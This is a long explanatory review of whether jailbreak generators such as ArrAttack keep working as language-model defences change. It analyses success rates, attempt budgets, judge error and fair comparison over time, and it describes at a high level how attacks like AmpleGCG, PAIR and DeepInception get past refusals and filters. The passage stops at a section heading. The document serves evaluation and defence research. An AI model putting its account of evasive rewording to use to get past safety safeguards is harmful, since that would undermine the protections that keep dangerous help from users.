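# Can a universal jailbreak generator trained on one model keep working as defences change?

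## What a jailbreak generator is and what keeping pace would mean

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer anyway. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reviews two years of tests on leading models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff found a jailbreak for every system they tried.

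*Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide for general readers, traces the weakness to a conflict between two aims. Developers want a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them. Safety training cannot cover every way of phrasing a request, and the same model may answer differently when someone sends the same words twice. An attacker who is refused can therefore easily reword the request or send it again, and a jailbreak generator automates both.

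### From a fixed prompt to a generator

The simplest jailbreak is a piece of text that people copy and paste. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected such prompts from 2023 and split each into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful question. Users can keep the same exploit and change the payload. One website at the time ranked exploits by its users' votes. Reusing an exploit is convenient for attackers, but it also makes the exploit easy to catch, because a defender who has seen it once can look for it again.

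A jailbreak generator is a language model that takes a harmful request and returns a reworded prompt meant to get that request past the safeguards. Given the same request again, it returns a different prompt, so the defender has no single string to block. The defender has to find a feature the generator's prompts share, recognise the request despite the rewording, or check the answer before the user sees it. Finding a shared feature may be easier than it sounds, because a generator trained on a narrow set of past successes could well produce patterns that a detector can learn, but this has to be tested by experiment.

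*One Model Transfer to All* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that one such generator, ArrAttack, can get past many defences, and can do so on models not used in its training.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Writers on jailbreaks use the word "universal" in at least three ways.

"Universal" most often means universal across requests. The UK AI Security Institute reserves the term for an attack that works on a range of malicious requests to a given model, though the attack may not work on another model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree and counts how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique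 works on.

An attack can also be universal across models. An attacker develops it on a model they have access to and then uses it on another, which researchers call transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built text attacks against pairs of models that handle both images and text, and tried each attack on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across those 14 models, so a claim that an attack "transfers" is worth little without a list of the models tested.

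Finally, an attack can be universal across defences, meaning that it gets past different protective measures, including some that its makers never trained against. This kind of universality matters most for how long a generator keeps working. A generator is designed to aim for the first kind, because it accepts any request as input. Each of the other two kinds needs separate evidence.

### The kinds of defence

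The target of an attack is rarely a bare model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, distinguishes measures at the level of the model from measures at the level of the system around it. Research on jailbreaks deals mainly with five kinds:

- Safety training changes the model itself, so that it refuses harmful requests.
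- Added instructions are a fixed protective text that the defender attaches to every user's message.
- Altered or repeated inputs work by disruption: the defender paraphrases the prompt, or runs several slightly scrambled copies and combines the answers, in the hope that an attack which depends on exact wording will fall apart.
- Changed decoding intervenes while the model picks each next word, and tilts the choice towards a safe answer.
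- Separate classifiers are smaller models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block what looks harmful. A cruder relative measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language, which catches strings of gibberish but has less to go on when the prompt is fluent.

Companies also use defences outside this list. Anthropic names access controls and offline monitoring, which is later analysis of how people have used a model. Neither applies when a researcher attacks a model on their own machine, so a generator's published success rate is usually measured against fewer defences than a real attacker would face.

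Defenders can change some of these measures much faster than others. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, whereas a company can replace a separate classifier far more often. (It needs to, because a detector left alone loses accuracy as attacks and ordinary requests change, an effect called drift.)

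Defences can change within weeks. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a way round its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on June 12. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figure, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. That figure covers one technique that the company knew about and could train against. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a generator that keeps rewording its prompts, which would be a harder test.

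### Success rates and the number of tries

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a violating answer within a stated number of tries, called the attempt budget. A judge, which can be a person or another model, decides whether an answer counts as a violation. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the rate is a fraction of requests, not answers. A request that gets a violating answer once in 50 tries therefore counts as much as one that gets a violating answer every time.

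The budget therefore does a great deal of work. If each try at a request succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with chance (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try. Its chance of succeeding at least once grows to about 60 per cent over 90 tries, although the attack has not improved.

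Allowing many tries per request can hide the fact that a generator is becoming less effective. Suppose a new defence halves the generator's chance of success per try, from 10 per cent to 5. With one try per request, the measured success rate also halves, but with 50 it falls only from over 99 per cent to about 92, and an evaluator may conclude that the defence hardly matters. This problem can arise in practice, since Li and colleagues allowed 50 newly generated prompts per request against two of their main targets and 200 against a third.

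The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on a whole test set with a single average p can give badly wrong results. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of success on a tenth of the requests and no chance on the rest, the average chance is 1 per cent, but no number of tries will raise the success rate above 10 per cent. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over values from 0 to 1. When k is large, the share of requests on which all k tries fail then falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a chance close to zero. With α at 0.4, a value they used in a simulation, doubling the number of tries reduces that share by about a quarter.

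Attacks differ in α, so which one is stronger can depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that one that altered only the surface of a prompt did worse than the other, ADV-LLM, with a single try but better with 15.

Evaluators can repair part of this after the fact if they log every try. Say that a request received n tries and c of them succeeded. An estimate of the chance of success within a smaller budget k is

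1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies this estimator to jailbreaks. It lets a reader compare an old test with a budget of 200 and a new one with a budget of 50 on the same footing, at least as far as the budget goes.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter convention, which counts an attack on a request only if all k tries succeed, so more tries lower the score. This is a sensible way to measure an attack's reliability, but the looser rule is the right one for measuring the safety of a deployed model, because an attacker who wants one harmful answer can ignore earlier refusals.

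### Four tests of a frozen generator

A generator is frozen if it gets no further training after a defence changes. It may still write as many new prompts as the budget allows, provided that the target's refusals do not alter how it writes them. Whether it keeps pace with changing defences depends on four questions that researchers can test separately, and the answers can differ.

1. Does it work on another model? This is the easiest test to run, since it only needs a second model. But the second model may be older than the generator or more weakly protected, and success against it shows transfer without showing anything about time.
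2. Does it work on a later version of the same model? Here the dates matter. The developer must have released the new version after the generator's training ended, and the evaluator must know exactly which version answered, because a company can change a hosted model and keep its name.
3. Does it work on a defence built after it? An unfamiliar defence is not necessarily a later one. A generator may beat a filter that was absent from its training and yet had been public for a year, which is evidence that its prompts generalise. It is weaker evidence that they would survive a defender's response. The harshest version of this test gives the defender samples of the generator's own output before he builds anything.
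4. Does it work on several defences at once? Separate results do not settle this. If two defences each let through 20 per cent of prompts, the pair might let through 4 per cent, should their failures be unrelated, or the full 20, should the same prompts slip past both.

Each test needs two reference points, measured with the same judge and the same budget. The first is the generator's success rate on its original target, which is the baseline for measuring any decline. The second is the success rate of the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute has seen systems answer some malicious requests directly, and those answers should not be counted as the generator's successes.

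Even with both, there is no natural threshold below which a generator stops working. If its success rate fell from 90 per cent to 10, it would no longer be useful for ranking attacks in a benchmark, but a patient criminal might still find 10 per cent enough.

### The refitted generator

In the fifth case, someone retrains the generator on the changed defence or adjusts it using feedback from that defence. This refitted generator may share its name and most of its design with the frozen one, but its success means something different. Success with a frozen generator shows that its prompts exploit something the defender's changes did not remove, whereas success with a refitted one shows that the method works again given the access, time and money the attacker spent on reapplying it. The method could therefore keep working indefinitely even if every frozen copy failed within weeks.

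Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, on leading systems released six months apart, show the gap, though the attackers were human experts. On the first system, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. On the second, an expert needed over 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak. The additional safeguards increased the effort roughly fortyfold, but both systems were eventually broken. A tester who stopped when the public attacks failed would have recorded the second system as secure.

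The difference between frozen and refitted attacks also limits what a defender may conclude from good results. Piet and colleagues state that they assume an attacker who does not know about their detector or does not tailor his jailbreaks to it, so their findings apply to frozen attacks. Extending them to refitted attacks would take a new experiment. Besides the success rate, the researchers would have to report how many queries the attacker used and what he could see of the defence during refitting, since a generator that needs a million visible verdicts from a filter poses a much smaller threat than one that needs a hundred.

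## What the main published test found

At ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, Li and colleagues presented ArrAttack, a jailbreak generator that rewrites a request as fluent prose with roughly the same meaning. They write in their abstract that many earlier attacks "fail to keep pace with the rapid development of defense mechanisms", and they present ArrAttack as one that does keep pace. Their experiments partly support this claim. ArrAttack got past a wider range of defences than rival attacks did, but Li and colleagues did not test it against a defence that had since been updated.

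### How they set up the test

The test targeted three open models, Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco, each with about 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on one machine. Llama-2 had gone through explicit safety training, so even without a jailbreak it gave a violating answer to only 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for Guanaco.

Li and colleagues tested six defences, one at a time, on each of three targets, for a total of 18 settings. DPP, RPO and PAT add a fixed protective text, SmoothLLM scrambles the prompt, a fifth defence paraphrases it, and SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses tokens. None of the settings included a separate classifier, the kind of defence that a company can replace fastest.

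Each setting used the same 196 harmful requests, so each request accounts for about half a percentage point of the success rate. ArrAttack had up to 50 attempts per request on Vicuna and Guanaco, and up to 200 on Llama-2, the hardest of the three to jailbreak. The main judge was a small classifier that labels an answer as a jailbreak or a refusal. A second judge, GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a violation.

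Li and colleagues describe a pool of 780 requests split into sets of 150, 579 and 196, but those add up to 925. The 579 were used to train the generator and overlap with neither of the other sets, so if the counts are right, at least 145 of the 196 test requests must also be among the 150. Those 150 were used to train an auxiliary scoring model that then helped select the generator's training data. This overlap weakens the test, though probably only slightly, because the generator never trained on the test requests themselves.

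### ArrAttack against an older generator

The most useful comparison in the paper is with AmpleGCG, because it is also a trained generator. Liao and Sun (2024) trained a language model to write gibberish strings that can make the target model comply when added to a harmful request. They reported 99 per cent success on Llama-2 with 200 attempts per request. Li and colleagues reran AmpleGCG with the same number of attempts, using their own requests and judge, and got 88 per cent.

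The table gives attack success rates by the main judge, except in the last row.

| | ArrAttack | AmpleGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | 50 or 200 | 200 |
| Average, no added defence (3 targets) | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Average, one added defence (18 settings) | 57.7% | 10.9% |
| Lowest of the 18 settings | 6.6% | 0% |
| Highest of the 18 settings | 95.4% | 41.3% |
| Average of the 18 settings, GPT-4 as judge | 42.8% | 10.2% |

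Without added defences, ArrAttack and AmpleGCG have similar success rates. With one defence in place, ArrAttack keeps about three-fifths of its success rate and AmpleGCG keeps less than an eighth. The number of attempts can't explain this gap, since AmpleGCG had 200 on all three targets and ArrAttack had only 50 on two of them.

The form of the prompts is a more likely explanation. A string of gibberish tends to depend on its exact characters, which scrambling and paraphrasing destroy, but a fluent sentence can lose a few letters and still mean the same thing. Li and colleagues scored how improbable the prompts were as ordinary English, with higher scores for less probable text. AmpleGCG's prompts averaged between about 2,550 and 4,060, depending on the target, and ArrAttack's between 51 and 64, slightly below the plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues did not run a filter for improbable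 text. Liao and Sun ran one against AmpleGCG, which still succeeded on 80 per cent of requests, but only after they had changed the form of its prompts to suit the filter.

AmpleGCG was narrow from the start, and its original test, mostly on models without added defences, had little chance of showing this. Its success rate fell from 99 per cent in a paper of April 2024 to 10.9 per cent in one published a year later, but the dates don't support the idea that newer defences caused the fall. SmoothLLM and the paraphrasing defence both date from 2023, before AmpleGCG appeared, and AmpleGCG averaged under 3 per cent against the first and about 18 per cent against the second.

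AmpleGCG was also no longer the newest generator of its kind. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a successor that, according to its title, reaches higher success rates in fewer attempts. Li and colleagues compare ArrAttack with the original AmpleGCG, not with this successor.

### The spread behind the average

ArrAttack's lowest result was on Vicuna with DPP, where it succeeded on 13 of the 196 requests. Its highest was on Guanaco with RPO, where it succeeded on 187. Both defences add a fixed text. On Vicuna, DPP's text cut ArrAttack's success rate from 98 per cent with no added defence to 7 per cent.

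The text that did so came from DPP, whose developers had optimised it for Mistral rather than Vicuna. On Llama-2, where a DPP text made for that model was available, ArrAttack still succeeded on 47 per cent of requests. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also did not test whether the borrowed text made Vicuna refuse harmless requests, which it may have done.

In 5 of the 18 settings, the protective text came from another model or was a general-purpose version, which might have made the attack easier. Leaving out those five changes ArrAttack's average only from 57.7 to 58.4 per cent.

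A more serious worry is that one of the six defences was involved in ArrAttack's training, because its training prompts were chosen partly using SmoothLLM on Llama-2. The other five were new to it, and its average over their 15 settings is 57.4 per cent, almost the same as over all 18. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM was also the defence that held up best against ArrAttack. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that the generator had learned something more general than how to beat one defence.

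Li and colleagues also compared ArrAttack with their own simpler rewording attack, which they had not prepared against any defence. Without added defences the two were about equal, at 97 and 96 per cent. Over 12 defended settings, ArrAttack averaged 58.6 per cent and the simpler attack 31.3. The two search for prompts in different ways, so their budgets do not match exactly. Preparing against one defence seems to have helped against others of the same period. It may or may not help against later defences, which could work differently.

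With GPT-4 as the judge, ArrAttack's average over the 18 settings falls from 57.7 to 42.8 per cent, and its lead over attacks that do not use a trained generator shrinks. Under the main judge, the best of those attacks is a version of AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written templates and averages 34.0 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of 69.52 per cent is relative to that average, not a gain in percentage points. Under GPT-4, the closest rival is ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside an innocent-looking task. It averages 32.4 per cent, which reduces ArrAttack's relative improvement to about 32 per cent. On Vicuna the two are almost level, at 41.7 and 41.4 per cent. ArrAttack ranks first in 17 of the 18 settings under the main judge and in 12 under GPT-4.

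Some of the answers counted as successes are mild. One of the three that Li and colleagues print describes how criminals use encryption and anonymity, but the original request had asked for instructions. The answer is no more detailed than an encyclopaedia entry and adds that the police have ways of tracing such people. A rewording can score well on similarity of meaning and still turn a request for help into a request for a description, which a model has less reason to refuse. We don't know how often this happened across the 196 requests, but it is one reason to give the lower figure at least as much weight as the higher one.

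### What the rates mean per attempt

On Llama-2, ArrAttack succeeded on 93.9 per cent of requests without an added defence and on 49.6 per cent, on average, with one. This drop of roughly half understates the effect of the defences, because the attack was allowed up to 200 attempts.

The formula for repeated attempts can be turned round to give the chance of success per attempt, p, from the success rate R within k attempts:

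p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k).

With k = 200, a success rate of 93.9 per cent corresponds to a chance of success per attempt, p, of about 1.4 per cent, and 49.6 per cent corresponds to about 0.34 per cent. So if all requests were equally hard, an average defence would have cut ArrAttack's chance per attempt to a quarter. An attacker would then need an average of about 290 attempts per success instead of about 70.

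AmpleGCG looks far worse by the same calculation. Its 88.3 per cent success rate on undefended Llama-2 works out to about 1.1 per cent per attempt, close to ArrAttack's. With a defence, its 3.1 per cent success rate works out to about 0.016 per cent per attempt, or one success in more than 6,000 attempts.

With a defence in place, Vicuna was about four times easier to jailbreak per attempt than Llama-2, and roughly as easy as Llama-2 with no added defence. ArrAttack's average success rates against the defended models were similar, at 51.7 per cent on Vicuna and 49.6 per cent on Llama-2, but it had 50 attempts on Vicuna and 200 on Llama-2.

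The assumption that all requests are equally hard is certainly wrong. Liao and Sun's figures for AmpleGCG on Llama-2 show this: it succeeded on 83 per cent of requests within 50 attempts, 93 per cent within 100 and 99 per cent within 200. If every attempt on every request had the same chance, a start of 83 per cent would lead to 97 per cent at 100 attempts and 99.9 at 200. The real curve flattens sooner, as one would expect if the easy requests fall first and the hard ones remain. (Attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect.)

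When requests differ in difficulty, the figures of 1.4 and 0.34 per cent are lower limits on the average chance of success per attempt. An easy request with a very high chance of success raises that average but still counts as at most one success. The fourfold drop is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

How well a defence protects Llama-2 against an attacker who makes more attempts depends on how the difficulty is distributed across requests. If every request has the same 0.34 per cent chance of success per attempt, the attacker would succeed on about half of requests within 200 attempts and about 75 per cent within 400. If the defence instead blocks half the requests completely and barely affects the rest, the success rate within 200 attempts would still be about half, but doubling the attempts would add almost nothing. Li and colleagues plot success against the number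 of attempts only for targets without an added defence, so their results cannot separate the two cases.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3

Li and colleagues also tested 50 ArrAttack prompts that had already worked on Llama-2 against GPT-4 and Claude 3, two of the leading commercial models of the time. The prompts succeeded 74 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 40 per cent on Claude 3. None of AmpleGCG's prompts worked on either model. ReNeLLM had the same success rate as ArrAttack on GPT-4 but only 8 per cent on Claude 3.

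All 50 prompts had already succeeded once, so the 74 per cent success rate does not measure the share of harmful requests on which ArrAttack would get past GPT-4. The sample is also small, so even if it were random, 20 successes out of 50 on Claude 3 would be compatible with a true rate between about 28 and 54 per cent. The paper does not state which version of GPT-4 or which of the three Claude 3 models it tested, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

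A second experiment is closer to how a generator would be used. Li and colleagues ran the generator they had trained on Llama-2 against other models, with fresh prompts and up to 200 attempts per request. Against GPT-3.5, ArrAttack and AmpleGCG both succeeded on about 90 per cent of requests within 25 attempts. Against GPT-4, AmpleGCG was still below 20 per cent after 200 attempts, which fits the 6 per cent that Liao and Sun found with the same number of attempts, while ArrAttack did much better. The two experiments show that a generator trained on a small open model could get past much larger closed ones around 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced the models tested, so the results give no estimate for the models people use today.

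### Breadth at one date

In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li and colleagues trained three generators for the 18 defended settings, one for each target, although the title suggests a single generator that works everywhere. They use "universal" to describe the auxiliary scoring model, not the generators. In the GPT-4 experiment, a single generator did transfer to other models, but they added no defences. No experiment in the paper tests one generator on an unfamiliar model with an added defence.

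The test did not measure whether ArrAttack keeps working as defences change. All six defences existed before Li and colleagues ran it, and nobody updated one after seeing ArrAttack's prompts. No target was a later version of the model its generator had trained on. The paper therefore answers the first of the four questions about a frozen generator, whether it works on another model, and part of the third, because five of the defences were unfamiliar to it. It leaves open whether ArrAttack works on a later version of its target, on a defence built after it, or on several defences at once. A generator could match ArrAttack's results in all 18 settings and still fail a month later if someone trained a classifier on a few thousand of its prompts.

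Liao and Sun came closest to a comparison over time when they ran one AmpleGCG generator on the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5. Its best success rate was 90 per cent on the older version and 99 per cent on the newer one, so an update does not necessarily make a model safer. But both versions were already available when Liao and Sun published, and the comparison covers only GPT-3.5.

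### Later tests

No published test of ArrAttack on newer defences was known as of October 2026. Researchers have since attacked RPO, one of the six defences, with methods adapted to it, but these did not include ArrAttack.

Later work on generators cites ArrAttack without running it again. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built new generators and compared the fluency of their prompts with that of AutoDAN and AmpleGCG. They criticise Li and colleagues for reporting only success and transfer rates, not how harmful the answers were. The criticism is fair, because some of the answers counted as successes are mild. However, their own remedy scores the prompt and not the target's answer, so it would not show how long a generator keeps working.

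Tests of new defences have mostly used older attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a defence on three kinds of harmful prompt and measures how well it rejects nine, six of which it has not seen. The nine do not include ArrAttack, and most are automated searches for strings of characters, such as GCG, which supplied AmpleGCG's training examples. *TERM* (2026) tests another new defence on seven families of attack, including ReNeLLM, and uses the same fixed prompts for every defence it compares on a given model. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but it does not test the main advantage of a generator, which is that it can write a new prompt after every refusal.

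## Why success rates from different dates are hard to compare

A generator's measured success rate can fall between two dates even though the generator, its target and the defences haven't changed, or hold steady while the generator gets worse. Either can happen if the second test uses a different judge, different instructions for the target, a different number of attempts or a different set of requests. Some of the variation is also due to chance.

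### The judge

In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B without added defences and scored the results with 19 judges. GCG, the automated search behind AmpleGCG, succeeded on 10 per cent of requests according to one small classifier and on 91 per cent according to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. Across all 19 judges, its success rate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent.

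Replacing a judge with its successor can make an attack seem less effective even when the target model has not changed. GCG scored 88 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge and 56 per cent with GPT-5. An evaluator who switched judges between two tests would have reported that GCG had lost over a third of its effectiveness. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 81 per cent with both judges, so it ranks below GCG with GPT-4 and far above it with GPT-5.

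Scores from one judge can't be converted into scores from the other, because the gap depends on the attack. PAIR, in which one model keeps rewording a request for another, scored 96 and 97 per cent with the two judges, and ReNeLLM scored 53 with both. Attacks like GCG may be especially sensitive to the choice of judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that strings of gibberish can confuse the target into rambling answers that some judges mistake for compliance. If they are right, a change of judge could change AmpleGCG's success rate a lot and ArrAttack's very little, since ArrAttack writes fluent prose.

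Chen and colleagues compare the judges with one another, not with human verdicts, so their results cannot show which judge is right. Close agreement between judges is also hard to interpret. AutoDAN's success rate was between 49 and 51 per cent with every judge, including one that gave 16 of the other 18 attacks a rate of 4 per cent or less. That agreement looks more like a quirk of the data than a consensus.

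In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open models under attack. They report that, on average, automated judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. However, the sample included only answers that another automated judge had already counted as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to hard cases, and judges should do better on a whole test.

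Chouldechova and colleagues' other main finding is that a judge's accuracy varies with the attack, the target model and the topic. This matters more for comparisons over time, because even the same judge may make different errors after the target is updated. They cite Claude 2.1, which had its own style of safe answer. Two judges often mistook these answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

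The more attempts a generator gets at each request, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. Suppose a generator never succeeds on a request, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, independently each time. The request still has about a 40 per cent chance of counting as a success within 50 attempts, and an 87 per cent chance within 200. Li and colleagues gave ArrAttack budgets of 50 and 200 attempts. Their judge may have made far fewer such errors, since most failed attempts probably ended in an obvious refusal, but with a large budget even rare errors can inflate the success rate.

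### Chance

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measures how much success rates depend on luck. Under its scoring rule, a jailbreak prompt counts as a success only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96 to 80 per cent.

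Most of this apparent unreliability in jailbreak prompts came from the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which minimises the randomness of a language model's output, and found that ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. With ten verdicts required, Crescendo, an attack that works over several turns of conversation, scored 86 per cent with the judge at temperature 0 and 32 per cent at temperature 1, but few papers report the judge's temperature.

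PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, a similar attack, throughout, and both stayed ahead of simple repeated sampling. Noise of this kind therefore affects claims about ageing, which compare success rates over time, more than it affects rankings of attacks tested together. The exact figures call for some caution because the paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove the randomness either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its answer exactly 98.5 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5 per cent of the time.

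Even with a perfect judge, measured success rates would still have sampling error. If a generator's true success rate is 50 per cent at both dates, and each test uses a fresh sample of 196 requests, the two results can easily differ by up to 10 points, or by up to 20 points with 50 requests each.

### The target's instructions

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same prompts to the same models, changing only the system prompt. They used five other system prompts, each describing a personality, such as a conscientious or an agreeable one, and none related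 to safety.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was in the default state. The largest rise was on Llama-2-7B, where LAA's success rate went from 2 per cent to 58 per cent when the system prompt described a conscientious person. A personality can also make an attack less successful. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 per cent to 2 per cent under the agreeable personality. For some combinations the rate hardly changed, including LAA on Vicuna, where it stayed between 94 and 98 per cent.

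Everyday instructions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts that people had shared online and tested LAA on Llama-2-13B under each. Its success rate was 14 per cent by default, 4 per cent when the model was told to act as a performance engineer and 64 per cent when it was told to act as a philosophy tutor. Rewording a prompt while keeping its general sense also changed the rate. The original agreeable prompt gave 6 per cent on this model, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18 per cent.

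Without a jailbreak, the models answered none of the harmful requests under any personality. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would have concluded that the system prompt had no effect on safety.

These shifts are as large as any change one might attribute to a year of better defences. If a company rewrites its chatbot's hidden system prompt between two tests, an unchanged generator may seem to become more or less effective even though the underlying model is the same. The five personalities and 15 roles tested are a small sample of those used in practice, and all seven models are open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect on today's leading systems is unknown.

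### Attempts and requests

The number of attempts allowed can differ greatly even within one published comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, one attack scored 89 per cent and GCG scored 31 per cent, but the first attack had 392 answers per request in which to find a success, while GCG had one.

The number of tries also affects the success rate of requests sent without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times, at a very high temperature, and their judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same requests with one try each, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come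 from the extra tries.

Some of those 160 requests were also not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Removing harmless requests from the set can make a generator seem to have become less effective over time. If a fifth of the requests are harmless and always get an answer, a generator that succeeds on half of the rest scores 60 per cent. Without the harmless requests, it scores 50 per cent.

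Success rates can vary widely between sets of harmful requests. With the conscientious system prompt, Park and colleagues measured a 56 per cent success rate for LAA on Llama-2-7B using 50 requests from the AdvBench set. On two other sets, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the rate was zero. The model, attack, system prompt and judge were the same in all three tests. An evaluator who had switched from AdvBench to either of the other sets would have concluded that the attack had stopped working.

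### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator tests a frozen generator in January and wants to know in October whether it has lost ground. The October test should change only the model version or defence under study, and keep or repeat the following:

- **Requests.** The wording should be identical, and someone should have checked that answering each request would break a stated rule.
- **Judge.** This means the same version at the same temperature, with people checking a sample of its verdicts at each date and for each target.
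- **Attempt budget.** The number of attempts per request should be the same at both dates, and the evaluator should log every one.
- **Target settings.** The system prompt should match word for word, and so should the temperature. Testing several system prompts would show whether a result depends on one of them.
- **Repeated runs.** Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three runs with different random seeds.
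- **Unattacked baseline.** At each date the target should also receive the plain requests, with as many attempts as the generator gets.

It also helps to retest the January target in October, alongside the new one. If the generator's success rate on the old target has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the measurement is different. Retesting is easy with an open model whose files the evaluator has kept. With a commercial model, the company may have withdrawn the old version or changed a system prompt that outsiders cannot see. The evaluator is then comparing two products and cannot isolate the effect of the model.

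### A decline made by the judge

For a test with one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let a be the true success rate, FNR the share of violating answers that the judge misses, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as violations. The measured rate is then, on average,

m = (1 − FNR) × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Park and colleagues checked two judges, GPT-4 and a keyword judge, against three human experts on 100 answers. The keyword judge counts any answer as a violation unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. Both judges had a false negative rate of 13.2 per cent, but the false positive rate was 53.2 per cent for the keyword judge and 4.8 per cent for GPT-4.

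A generator might truly succeed on 40 of every 100 requests in both January and October, while the evaluator uses the keyword judge in January and GPT-4 in October.

| Per 100 requests | January, keyword judge | October, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 40 | 40 |
| True successes the judge counts | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Harmless answers the judge counts | 31.9 | 2.9 |
| Measured success rate | 66.6% | 37.6% |

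The generator appears to have lost more than two-fifths of its strength, although it has not changed. The opposite switch, from GPT-4 to the keyword judge, can hide a real decline. If the true rate halves from 40 to 20 per cent at the same time, the measured rate rises from 37.6 to 59.9 per cent.

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (m − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

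This correction gives 40 per cent for both dates in the table. But the divisor for the keyword judge is 0.336, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of about three points in the corrected rate. The judges' error rates are also uncertain. Park's percentages imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 3 of 62 harmless answers, which is compatible with a true FPR between about 2 and 13 per cent.

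Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct. In this example it gives 34.7 per cent at both dates, which removes the false decline. The figure is still too low because the correction ignores the violations the judge missed. The evaluator would need to estimate that share separately for each date.

A better solution is to keep the January answers and score them again with the October judge. The scores then need no correction, as long as the judge is equally accurate on the old and new targets' answers. People can check that on a sample from each.

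## Whether attacks carry over to other models and later versions

Someone may use a frozen generator against a model it was not trained on, or the developer may replace the generator's original target with a newer version. Research on the first case explains why attacks transfer between models, and it gives some reason to expect that a generator will remain partly effective against a newer version of its target.

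### Why a prompt made for one model works on another

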